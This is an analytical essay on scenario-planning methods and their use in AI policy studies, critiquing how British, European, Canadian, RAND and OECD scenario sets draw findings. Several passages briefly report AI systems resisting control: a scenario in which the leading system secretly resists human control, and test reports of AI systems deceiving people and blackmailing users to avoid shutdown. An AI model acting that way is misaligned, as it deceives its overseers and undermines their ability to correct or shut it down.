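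Extreme cases can mark the limits of a single quantity, but not of many quantities at once. If ten factors can each be high or low, four scenarios cover only four of the 1,024 combinations of extremes. The worst case may also lie between the extremes. Suppose a government relies on the leading AI company to pause voluntarily when its systems become dangerous. If rivals are years behind, the company can stop without losing its lead. If they are level with it, all the companies may agree to stop, since none gives up a lead. But if rivals are six months behind, the leader fears being overtaken and the others hope to overtake it, so the pause fails. A planner who tested only the two extremes would miss this failure and approve the policy.

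Features that all the scenarios share also need caution, because usually one group writes the whole set and carries its assumptions into every story. If all five scenarios have the leading AI companies in the United States, the writers may have good evidence for that, or they may never have considered anything else. Betz reports an analysis by Christian Voigt of energy studies for Greenpeace and the European Commission. All the scenarios that met ambitious climate targets had some feature in common, such as a drastic fall in energy demand, and the studies treated that feature as necessary. But they had not examined every way of meeting the targets, so they could show only that lower demand might help.

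### When counting scenarios brings in probabilities

Exploratory scenarios come without probabilities, but readers can infer them without noticing. In 2011 the energy researchers Volker Krey and Leon Clarke compared 162 global energy scenarios and inferred that some renewable sources were "more likely to play an important role than others". The IPCC used the same scenarios but did not draw that inference. Betz sides with the IPCC. The number of scenarios with a feature reflects how often researchers produced it. Treating that number as a probability requires assuming that all the models are equally likely to be right, and that together they either cover every possibility or are a random sample of possible models. Researchers have no grounds for either assumption, since they tend to build models that resemble each other.

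Averaging across scenarios introduces probabilities in the same way. In the invented example below, planners give each of two policies a score out of ten in each of three scenarios. A policy's regret in a scenario is the difference between its score and the best available score.

| Policy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 2 | 5.67 | 3 |
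| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.33 | 2 |

Policy A has the higher average score, but the average weights the three scenarios equally, as a forecaster would who thought them equally likely. A is 2 points ahead in each of the first two scenarios and 3 points behind in the third. If these are the only possible futures and the third has probability *p*, A has the higher expected score when 2(1 − *p*) > 3*p*, or when *p* is below 40 percent. Equal weights set *p* at 33 percent, which favors A without any argument about how likely the third scenario is.

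The weights also depend on how the future is divided into scenarios. If the third scenario is split into two, one with a crisis beginning in spring and the other in autumn, and both keep the original scores, A's average falls to 4.75 and B's to 5.25. B now ranks higher, although nothing has changed in the world or in anybody's knowledge of it.

A planner can avoid assigning probabilities by choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret. In the original three scenarios, A has regrets of 0, 0 and 3, and B has regrets of 2, 2 and 0. The rule therefore favours B, whose maximum regret is 2, compared with 3 for A. Splitting a scenario doesn't affect the result, which is an advantage over averaging.

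Adding a scenario can change the result a great deal. Suppose there is a fourth in which A scores 9 and B scores 3. The largest regret for B is now 6, while for A it is still 3, so the rule selects A. The fourth scenario would have the same effect even if its chance were one in a million, as long as the planners kept it in the set.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. In the first three scenarios, for example, adding a policy C that scores 10, 0 and 0 raises the best available score in the first scenario. The largest regrets become 3 for A, 4 for B and 7 for C, so the rule selects A instead of B.

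Robustness also depends on which scenarios are on the list. If planners accept any score of 4 or more, B is robust across the first three scenarios and A is not. If they add the fourth scenario, neither policy is robust. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Betz cites, holds that where the line is drawn between the possible and the impossible influences a decision as much as the decision rule does.

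Some readers choose the scenario they like, in effect treating it as certain. In 2015 auditors estimated for the German government that dismantling the country's nuclear power stations would cost between 29.9 and 77.4 billion euros, depending on the scenario. The energy companies had set aside 38.3 billion. The economics minister took the report to show that these reserves were sufficient, which holds in the cheapest scenario, but in the most expensive one they would be 39.1 billion short.

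Experts disagree on whether scenarios should have explicit probabilities, but anyone who averages across scenarios has already given them some.

### How planners build a set

The choice of scenarios matters because so much depends on which ones are in the set. The most common technique for choosing them is the two-by-two grid, which came out of Pierre Wack's work at Shell. Bishop and colleagues regret that it has become so dominant that most practitioners do not know how many other techniques exist.

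To make a grid, planners pick two of the uncertain factors that matter most to them and give each two opposite values. The four combinations become four stories. For AI, one axis might run from slow to fast progress and the other from cooperation to rivalry between governments. The stories differ clearly, and a reader can see at once why.

The grid deliberately varies only two factors, which limits what planners can conclude from it. Every other factor either stays the same in all four stories or changes to suit the plot. If AI systems are easy to control in all four, the set can't show how a policy would perform if they were hard to control. If they are hard to control only in the stories with rivalry, planners can't tell whether the rivalry or the control problem made a policy fail. The choice of axes also matters, since ten uncertain factors give 45 possible pairs and each grid tests a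 policy against only one of them.

Morphological analysis covers more possibilities. Analysts list the factors, give each several possible values, and consider every combination. Four factors with three values each make 81 combinations. Analysts can check each pair of values from different factors, which takes 54 judgements, and rule out every combination that contains an incoherent pair. With eight such factors there are 6,561 combinations but only 252 pairs. Godet developed a computer program for the method.

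Suppose an analyst decides that explosive progress in AI is incompatible with a shrinking supply of chips. With four factors of three values each, ruling out that pair removes nine of the 81 combinations. If the analyst is wrong, since better software might produce explosive progress on fewer chips, later stress tests will omit nine possible futures. Checking only pairs can also leave impossible combinations in the study, because three values may be compatible two at a time but not all together.

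Morphological analysis also leaves out any factor that nobody put on the list. It usually produces more combinations than anyone can write up, so analysts pick a handful, and a policy that passes has been shown to be robust only across those. The share of surviving combinations that include an outcome doesn't indicate how probable it is. If half of them include explosive progress, that reflects how the analysts divided up the factors and which pairs they ruled out.

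### Running thousands of cases

With a computer, analysts can test a policy in thousands of cases instead of choosing a handful. The idea grew partly out of an argument at RAND. In 1982, as a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics there challenged their combat modeller colleagues to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight could be worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions.

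Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, which uses such models for a different purpose. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts and decision-makers first agree on the goals, the available policies, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them. The analysts then run each policy through the model many times, with different values for the uncertain factors. They look for the conditions under which a policy fails to meet the goals, revise the policy to cope with those conditions, and test it again.

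The search for those conditions is called scenario discovery. An algorithm looks for a short description that picks out most of the failures and few of the successes. Suppose a policy fails in 1,200 of 10,000 runs. The algorithm might find that 1,000 runs combine very fast progress with a shortage of inspectors, and that the policy fails in 900 of them. Those two conditions cover 75 percent of the failures, and the policy fails in 90 percent of the runs where both hold. The analysts can then write up that combination as a scenario. Unlike a quadrant of a grid, they chose it for its effect on the policy, and other people can repeat the search.

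An early RAND study compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. Its model had thirty uncertain inputs, and the researchers generated 1,611 futures that reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000 but whose emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Taxes alone and a combination of taxes and subsidies consistently did better than subsidies alone or no action. The combination usually had lower regret than taxes alone, except where climate damage was small or new technology faced few barriers. The researchers then ran a computer search of the inputs they had not yet examined and found no future that overturned this result.

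They calculated which probabilities would favour each policy instead of choosing the probabilities themselves. This is the same step as finding the 40 percent threshold for policies A and B. People who disagree about the future can then see whether their disagreement affects the decision.

The share of runs in which a policy fails depends on the range of inputs analysts sample, so it is not the probability that the policy will fail, even with thousands of runs. Suppose a policy fails whenever a certain growth rate exceeds 8 percent. If analysts sample growth rates evenly from 0 to 10 percent, it fails in 20 percent of the runs. If they sample evenly from 0 to 20 percent, the same policy fails in 60 percent.

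Analysts who treat all cases alike also assume, often without saying so, that the uncertain factors vary independently. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* tested whether such assumptions matter in the Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of rights-holders share limited water. The researchers drew cases from recent history, climate projections, reconstructions of the distant past, and a wide range that spanned the other three. The ranking of users by robustness changed depending on which set of cases they used. According to *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, most measures of robustness are also sensitive to the scenarios in which a system performs poorly, so a minority of unfavourable scenarios may determine the result.

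The choice of scenarios does not always change which plans look best. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) compared 4,611 pollution plans for an imaginary lake, using scenarios spread evenly, clustered around four different futures or lined up from best to worst. The choice often changed a plan's robustness score by more than 10 percent, but it mostly left the ranking of the plans unchanged, and the ranking matters more to someone choosing a plan. How widely the scenarios were spread usually mattered more than how many there were. McPhail and colleagues expect these results to be specific to their case, and they cite a study of airport planning in which the ranking did change. In that study, a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, and lost to it when they covered a wide range.

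Robust decision making often recommends a policy that does well enough in a wide range of cases over one that does best in a few. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine this principle, robust satisficing, from the standpoint of philosophical decision theory in *Tough enough?*. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a wider range. If one policy does well in 9,000 runs and its rival in 7,000, the first covers the wider range only if the runs count equally, which is the same assumption that favoured A over B. That assumption is unnecessary if the first policy does well wherever its rival does, and in other cases too.

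*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making to governments preparing for AI crises. Governments would develop a broad set of AI scenarios and work out which capabilities each would require. The resulting list would be far longer than they could afford, so they would favour capabilities that are valuable in many futures and cheap protection against the worst ones. If a precaution really is cheap, a government can justify it without knowing how likely the disaster is.

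For AI, the hard part is building the model. Models of lakes and rivers are based on measurements, and the carbon study could at least check its futures against fifty years of history. No such record exists of how governments behave when AI systems do most AI research. A model of that behaviour, like the model behind the dates in *AI 2027*, would mostly reflect its makers' judgements. Running it ten thousand times would show what follows from those judgements. This can expose a contradiction or a weak point in a plan, but it can't account for a factor that the makers never considered.

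In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prioritise measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI development takes, and that keep its options open. This is a sensible aim under deep uncertainty, but no set of scenarios could show that a strategy achieves it, because the aim covers every course and a set covers only some. Keeping options open partly addresses this problem, since it lets a government respond to a future that was not in the set.

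### Signs to watch for and questions to research

Planners who know the conditions under which a policy fails can watch for signs of them, which the literature calls signposts. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* suggests that governments agree on signposts in advance and revisit their choices when one appears. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives two examples for AI. Planners should revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which AGI is far off if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

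As with the early predictions of *AI 2027*, a sign is useful only if it is more likely in one scenario than in another. AI companies' revenue could grow quickly both in a scenario where several companies stay level and in one where a single company pulls a year ahead, so growing revenue would not help tell the two apart, but a widening gap between the top two companies would. A widening gap would also fit scenarios outside the set, such as one where the second-place company goes bankrupt, so it is evidence against the first scenario without proving the second.

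Some signs may become visible too late to act on, or only to insiders. Companies and governments have reasons to hide how advanced their AI is, and METR needed access to Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up research there. A government that plans to wait for such a sign therefore needs a way to see it and enough time to act afterwards. Otherwise it has to prepare before the sign appears.

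A scenario set can also show which questions to research. In the example with policies A and B, the choice depends on whether the third scenario has more than a 40 percent chance, so evidence about which of the first two is more likely would not help. Sometimes research questions come up while people are still writing a scenario. AI Futures Project wanted a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before AI can replace the best programmers. The writers realised that a reliable agreement would need technology to verify that both sides were complying, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and also changed their own policy priorities.

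## Do published exploratory AI scenarios claim more than they can show?

Organisations that publish exploratory scenarios about AI usually say that the stories are not predictions. Many of them also publish key findings, some of which are predictions. A study can contain good evidence besides its stories, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but a finding may be supported by the stories, by other evidence or by nothing.

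### How the British government built its scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives civil servants five possible futures for testing their policies. The office wrote a first set in 2023 and published it in 2025. It rewrote the set for June 2026 because AI systems, investment and international politics had changed a great deal.

More than 70 experts contributed to the first set. The office picked five factors that were both important to the future of AI and highly uncertain, and gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. It then checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that looked incoherent or implausible, leaving 13. Experts voted to choose the five most diverse and informative of these.

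The vote favoured futures that differed from each other and did not assess which were most likely, so it could have selected an unusual future over a likely one that resembled the others.

The 2026 set has six uncertain factors, because the office now separates how widely people use AI from how many workers it displaces. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each factor.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
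|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete to build the best systems. A high score for security means that AI systems mostly act as intended and that misuse is limited.

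In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI disrupts less than people expected. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, almost catch up with the best private ones, and criminals use them. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, yet people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, equally capable AI replaces many workers, and two American companies dominate the market. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and the leading system secretly resists human control.

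The office did not assess how likely the scenarios were. It also left out any action by the UK government, so that departments could add their own policies and test them. Both choices suit a stress test, but they limit the conclusions the scenarios can support.

The executive summary lists seven key findings and attributes them to research, expert consultation and scenario analysis together. A later chapter repeats them as themes that recur across most or all of the futures, and there the office warns readers not to treat them as predictions. Anyone who reads only the summary will see "will continue" and "is expected to" without that warning beside them.

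### Rising capabilities

The first finding is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". They increase in all five scenarios because the office defined the lowest capability score as a level substantially above the systems of 2026. No scenario on that scale could show a stall.

Four months earlier, in the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) described a future in which AI levels off at about today's capabilities. They judged that the evidence could not exclude it.

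The measurements that the Government Office for Science collected support this finding well, and better than the scenarios do. The office cites METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time, which rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The computing performance of the leading clusters of AI chips has doubled every ten months since 2020. The office also gives reasons for a slowdown. Public text written by people may run out before 2030, growth in computing power may slow, and the present type of model may have basic limitations. These are mostly reasons to expect progress to slow rather than stop. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up makes a stall at the level of June 2026 look even less likely.

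The same measurements cast doubt on how the office labels its futures. It describes the AI capability in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, where AI completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer, as a continuation of current trends. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly 14 times the 12 hours measured in February 2026, so AI would need almost four more doublings to reach that level. At the doubling time of about seven months given in the office's evidence annex, this would happen in spring 2028. The office's own figures for 2024 to 2026 imply a much faster pace. They rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months, a 180-fold increase, which is seven and a half doublings or about one every three months. At that pace AI would reach month-long tasks early in 2027.

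At either pace, progress would have to slow for AI to only just reach month-long software tasks in 2030. The office points out that this measure covers software and similar tasks at partial reliability, and that its trajectories do not extrapolate any single benchmark. That is a fair reason not to expect AI to master all office work by 2028. But a civil servant who assumes the middle scenarios follow the current trend may be planning for slower progress than the trend suggests. The office needed to support labels such as "continued" with data, as it would any other forecast, because they make claims about the world.

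### A concentrated market and rapid adoption

According to another finding, the market for the most advanced AI is "expected to remain highly concentrated". But concentration varies across the scenarios. It is high in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, moderate in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, and low in Open Frontier, where many companies and nations compete. The office had listed the distribution of AI among its critical uncertainties. An uncertain factor can still have a most likely value, but it can't be identified from five scenarios without probabilities.

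According to the annex, a few American companies lead, several Chinese ones follow, and Nvidia holds 92 percent of the market for the processors that most AI systems use. The largest training runs will probably cost over a billion dollars each by 2027. Few companies can afford that, so there is good reason to expect a small group to stay in front. But an open-weight model of equal capability appears about three months after a leading closed one. The office allows for this by adding that many capabilities will become cheap and common behind the frontier.

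The expectation also depends on the pace of progress. In Open Frontier, progress slows after a conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and cheaper open models have time to catch up. The office notes in its annex that slower progress may narrow the gap between open and closed models. A more careful finding would be that the market will probably stay concentrated if progress stays fast. Without that condition, a department might prepare only for dependence on a few American suppliers, and not for the possibility that hostile groups could download systems nearly as good as the best.

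The office comes closest to counting scenarios in its finding on adoption, where it writes that commercial and security pressures drive "rapid and extensive adoption in most futures". Three of the five scenarios score 4 or 5 for adoption. However, the 2023 counterpart of one of them, Transformation Economy, scored 3. The office raised the score to 5 because the scenario's job losses would require many more firms to use AI. The change makes the story more coherent but not more likely. With the old score, only two of the five scenarios would score above 3.

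The writers had also assumed that more capable AI leads to more use, so every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. They concede that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if law, culture or organisational habits get in the way, but none of their scenarios shows such a future.

Separate evidence supports the milder claim that adoption will keep growing. ChatGPT went from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. But only around one in four firms uses AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms use it.

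The weakest claim, in a finding about the benefits of AI, is that gains from AI are "expected to become the main source" of continued productivity growth in the UK. Neither the scenarios nor the annex supports this expectation. In the Slow Burn scenario, AI brings minimal economic uplift. In the annex, the office reports productivity gains of up to 56 percent on particular tasks, but adds that nobody knows whether or when these will turn into gains for whole firms or the economy.

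### Harm "without government intervention"

The office also finds that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm "without government intervention". This can mean that serious harm is possible if governments do nothing, or that government action would prevent it.

The report supports the first meaning. Take-Off describes one path to severe harm, in which developers under competitive pressure give a deceptive system control of critical infrastructure. The annex adds evidence that parts of this path already exist. In tests, AI systems have deceived people to reach their goals and blackmailed users to avoid shutdown. In 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work. The office also says that no known method reliably keeps AI systems aligned with their operators' intentions.

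To support the second meaning, someone would have to compare futures in which governments act differently. The office excluded British intervention from every scenario, so none of them shows a British policy working or failing. Take-Off gives some reason for doubt, because its dangerous system is American and the UK has lost much of its international influence. According to the annex, no country can guarantee security alone.

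Other governments do act in the scenarios. In Transformation Economy, for instance, the US government uses a range of policies to influence AI companies. The UK is not entirely excluded either. In Augmented Growth, the European Union and the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, agree on shared safety standards, which British ministers would presumably have had to approve.

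Comparing scenarios does not show the effect of government action. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI and opposite scores for global cooperation, 5 and 1, but similar security scores, 5 and 4. This comparison is not evidence that cooperation makes little difference to security at that level of capability, or that cooperation keeps AI safe, because the two stories also differ in other ways and the scores record the writers' judgement.

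The office never says outright that British policy would avert the harm, and its advice to test policies against all five scenarios is sound. But a minister could still read "without government intervention" as evidence for a particular intervention, and that evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### A health department that kept three futures

The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios. It treated high AI capability as a baseline and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It considered the question for health services to be how the UK uses advanced AI and who benefits from it, not whether such AI will exist. It wanted to find actions that would work in several plausible futures.

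Any actions the British department found are robust only if AI becomes very capable. All three scenarios also have high adoption. In Slow Burn, by contrast, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare, so a hospital that had planned for fewer staff might find itself short of them. Dutch planners narrowed their set in the same way when they kept only the high-growth scenarios for the Randstad. The British department had a better reason to narrow its set, given the evidence that capabilities are rising, but that evidence doesn't settle how far patients and hospitals will accept AI.

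### Choosing futures because they are disruptive

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, states that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", but one of its own five scenarios, Plateau, is fairly mild. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI automates AI research and whether one actor or many control advanced AI, and each has two endings. In Plateau's first ending, "A bright winter", an enormous training run in 2027 brings only modest gains. AI stocks fall and some start-ups close, but most people have time to adapt. Creative workers use AI tools and keep their jobs, and large companies defend themselves well against cybercrime. By 2029 people increasingly see AI as just another tool.

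The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, chose its scenarios partly because they were thought-provoking. It began with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed important and reasonably independent, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer has a clear lead. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. It then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. It considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it.

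Filtering scenarios for relevance to policy removes futures in which little goes wrong, because they give policymakers less to do. The team left out the case in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, and explains that this was "not because it is unlikely". The shortage of non-disruptive futures in the set therefore reflects how the team chose scenarios and is not evidence of how likely such futures are.

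Some exclusions rested on judgements of plausibility that other experts may dispute. The team ruled out a full American-Chinese arms race in a world where AI cannot yet greatly speed up AI research, and that one judgement removed a quarter of the 512 combinations. Yet the British Open Frontier scenario comes close to the excluded future. In it, AI progress has slowed, AI has not fully automated AI research, and the world has split into American and Chinese blocs that attack each other's computer systems.

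The Centre for Future Generations writes in its commentary that "across our scenarios we see rapid transformation ahead", whatever level of AI capability it assumed. This treats a feature shared by the stories it wrote as a finding. The Centre also offers evidence from outside the scenarios. The language-learning company Duolingo requires teams to show that AI can't do a job before they hire a person. AI systems have outperformed doctors at diagnosis. Hollywood writers and actors have gone on strike over AI, and the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China.

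These examples show that AI had already disrupted some workplaces and some international trade by 2025. If "non-disruptive" means that nothing important changes, such a future is unlikely, because important things had changed before the think tank published. If it means that most people have time to adapt and few institutions break, a handful of examples gives little evidence of how likely it is. "A bright winter" would count as disruptive in the first sense but hardly at all in the second. The think tank goes further and concludes that current systems could fundamentally reshape society even without further breakthroughs. That depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and how many workers it replaces, which the examples do not measure.

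Events have since strengthened the case against Plateau as written. In that scenario, data and investment run short and progress has largely levelled off by late 2026, but METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was speeding up. A plateau could still come later, at a much higher level of capability, but AI at that level could also disrupt much more.

### "Increasing plausibility" as a reason to act

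A Canadian study was even more open about choosing extreme scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives took part. The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition into 30 possible scenarios. They selected five, focusing mainly on the more extreme ones because these are more challenging and people tend to neglect them.

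Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030. In Hypercompetition, several companies or states control a superintelligence, in Hyperpower a single actor does, and in Rogue ASI nobody can. The other two are AI Stall, in which capabilities barely improve, and Precarious Precipice, in which AI advances quickly but stops short of AGI.

Unlike the British office, Cass-Beggs and da Mota comment on likelihood. They call the assumption behind AI Stall highly unrealistic, and think humans are highly unlikely to control superintelligence, at least if it arrives soon. By their own account, three of the five scenarios are therefore improbable. They included AI Stall to mark the lower limit of what could happen, and the two scenarios with controllable superintelligence because some companies and governments are aiming for them. Choosing scenarios for these reasons is legitimate, provided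 that nobody later treats the five as a sample of likely futures.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios because of their "increasing plausibility", the short time that may remain and the scale of the risks. If a plausible future is one that could happen, it can't become steadily more plausible, so the phrase makes sense only as a claim that these futures are becoming more likely. Describing them in detail doesn't support that claim. The support has to come from the other evidence that Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention, including the current pace of progress, company investment, and experts' forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which have moved earlier. They also cite companies that expect AGI as early as 2027, while warning that companies may have reasons to exaggerate. The AI 2027 team brought forecasts forward during 2026, which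 supports the same claim.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota also argue, rightly, that governments would be irresponsible to have no plan for AGI or superintelligence even if it had only a five percent chance of arriving within five years. However, a five percent chance justifies some measures and not others. Suppose a disaster has a five percent chance of happening, and a measure would prevent a tenth of the harm if it did. On average, the measure prevents half a percent of the harm, so it is worth its cost only if the total harm would be more than 200 times that cost. Emergency plans and monitoring would easily pass this test against a catastrophe. A worldwide limit on the use of AI might not, because it would cost far more.

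Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend both "no regrets" policies, which are useful in most or all of the futures, and "necessary bets", which respond to one. Governments would normally start with the first group and keep the second in reserve. The pair suggest that governments may need to implement both as soon as possible, and say that the costs of acting now are relatively modest. But some of the bets conflict. The bet for AI Stall is to promote rapid adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while the bet for Precarious Precipice is to set international limits on overall adoption if necessary. A government can prepare for both but can't fully carry out both, and to choose between them it needs a view about which future is more likely.

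### Agreement between studies

Several studies reach the same conclusion about a slowdown. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect unprecedented transformation even if AI stays at its 2026 level, and the Centre for Future Generations expects much the same. The studies' agreement is not independent evidence, because many of the same people worked on them.

The Centre for Future Generations received feedback on its scenarios from Cass-Beggs and da Mota, from Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD paper, and from Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI 2027 team. The British office's list of expert advisers and reviewers includes Hobbs and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who advised the Centre for Future Generations. The OECD paper's fastest trajectory and the British Take-Off scenario also share an almost identical sentence about robots handling complex tasks in changing environments.

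Sharing reviewers is normal in a small field and probably improved each study. But an assumption the reviewers have in common could pass through every review unnoticed, which weakens the studies' agreement as evidence. The British office did not fully agree, suggesting that in Slow Burn the economic legacy of AI could stay modest, like that of computers and the internet in the 1990s.

### Studies that claim less

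Two other sets stay closer to what their scenarios can support. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight futures. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), the newsletter announcing the report, frames its question as a condition: if AGI emerges, how might it affect the world order? A copy on the website geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises three of the futures. In "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI, which strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction.

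Stories can support claims about what AGI could do to the balance of power if each story is coherent, and whether AGI will emerge is outside the question. Readers might go further and conclude from the first two futures that the United States should centralise its AGI development, but they would need evidence that centralisation causes an American lead and would not just as easily help China.

The OECD paper makes the most modest claims. Hobbs and colleagues describe four trajectories to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and give them no probabilities. They conclude that the evidence they collected up to October 2025 is insufficient to discount any of them. They support this claim about possibility with a review of research and interviews with nine experts, and note that their scenarios do not cover every plausible future.

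Such a cautious conclusion gives policymakers little guidance because it allows for everything from a stall to superintelligence. The interviews are more informative, and a reader can use them as a small survey of forecasts. The experts mostly expected AI in 2030 to match the two middle trajectories, though with low confidence and much disagreement. Claims about what is possible also go out of date. The OECD paper treated a stall at roughly the level of late 2025 as possible, but by the following June the British office had set its lowest score well above the AI of 2026.

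### The claims and their support

| Study | Claim | Kind of claim | Actual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Capabilities will continue to increase | Likelihood | Strong evidence in the annex. The scenarios add nothing, because the scale excludes a stall. |
| Government Office for Science | The frontier market will probably stay concentrated | Likelihood | Fair evidence in the annex, mainly if progress stays fast. The scenarios disagree. |
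| Government Office for Science | Adoption is rapid and extensive in most futures | Likelihood, if "futures" means more than the five stories | A count of three scenarios out of five. Separate evidence shows that adoption is growing. |
| Government Office for Science | AI will become the main source of UK productivity growth | Likelihood | None in the scenarios or the annex. |
| Government Office for Science | Serious harm could occur without government intervention | Possibility | Take-Off and the annex. Neither shows that intervention would prevent the harm. |
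| Centre for Future Generations | Non-disruptive scenarios are unlikely | Likelihood | Examples of disruption by 2025, enough for a weak reading of "disruptive". The team selected the scenarios partly for disruption. |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Governments should act now because extreme scenarios are increasingly plausible | Recommendation based on likelihood | Separate evidence of shorter forecasts, and a sound argument for preparing. Little support for carrying out every "necessary bet" at once. |
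| Pavel and colleagues | If AGI emerges, it could strengthen the United States or its rivals | Possibility, on a stated condition | The stories, if they are coherent. They have no bearing on whether AGI will emerge. |
| Hobbs and colleagues | The evidence cannot exclude any of four trajectories | Possibility | A research review and nine interviews, with evidence up to October 2025. |

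## When does a normative scenario justify a recommendation?

A government needs more than knowledge of what could happen to decide what to do. A normative scenario comes closer to a recommendation because it lists dated steps toward a goal. Its writer usually finds these steps by backcasting, or asking what would have to be in place shortly before the goal is reached, then what would have to be in place before that, and so on back to the present. Whether anyone should take the first step depends on several claims that the list does not establish.

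### From a goal to a recommendation

In the invented plan for 2040, inspectors from outside the companies can examine and halt any AI project. The plan's author worked back from that goal to a law, due by 2030, that makes AI companies keep records. To recommend the law, the author has to argue that inspection is worth what people would give up for it, that the steps would bring it about, that the people involved can and will take them, and that trying is better than the alternatives even though it may fail.

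Describing a future cannot show that it is worth having. A detailed story can help readers decide, since people often find out what they want by seeing it spelled out. But whether extra safety is worth slower progress and less commercial secrecy is a value judgement. The author has to state and defend that judgement, and whose judgement should count is a separate question.

The claim that a scenario's steps lead to its goal needs causal evidence. Backcasting can make this claim look stronger than it is, because someone working backwards from the goal can nearly always think of something that could have produced each stage. To justify a recommendation, each step must also make the next one reasonably likely. A law on record-keeping could lead to effective inspection, for example, but companies could also respond by keeping useless records or moving their research abroad. After working back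 to the present, a writer therefore needs to work forward again and ask at each stage what else might happen.

Working backwards from a goal also leads authors to say that a step "must" happen, as in "by 2030, the law must require records". The step is necessary only on the path the scenario describes. Governments might reach the same goal by instead requiring chips that report how their owners use them. To show that a step is necessary, an author has to show that every path to the goal includes it. The energy studies made this mistake when they treated falling demand as necessary after examining only some of the paths.

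Most plans also depend on people whom the planner does not control. An American president can choose to offer China a treaty but has to predict whether China will accept, so a plan that relies on the treaty contains a forecast that needs the same support as any other. The recommendation doesn't need a forecast that the president will follow it, just as a doctor can rightly tell a patient to stop smoking while expecting the patient to carry on. But this exemption covers only the person who receives the advice. If the plan takes ten years, it also needs a forecast that later presidents will continue it, because the present one can't promise that they will.

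### What failure costs

A hypothetical plan has three steps. The first has a 0.4 chance of success, the second a 0.5 chance if the first succeeds, and the third a 0.6 chance if the first two succeed. Compared with not starting, completing the plan is worth 100, failing at the first step 0, failing at the second −10, and failing at the third −40.

| Outcome | Chance | Result | Chance × result |
|---|---|---|---|
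| Fails at the first step | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails at the second step | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | −10 | −2 |
| Fails at the third step | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08 | −40 | −3.2 |
| Completed | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12 | +100 | +12 |
| Expected gain | | | +6.8 |

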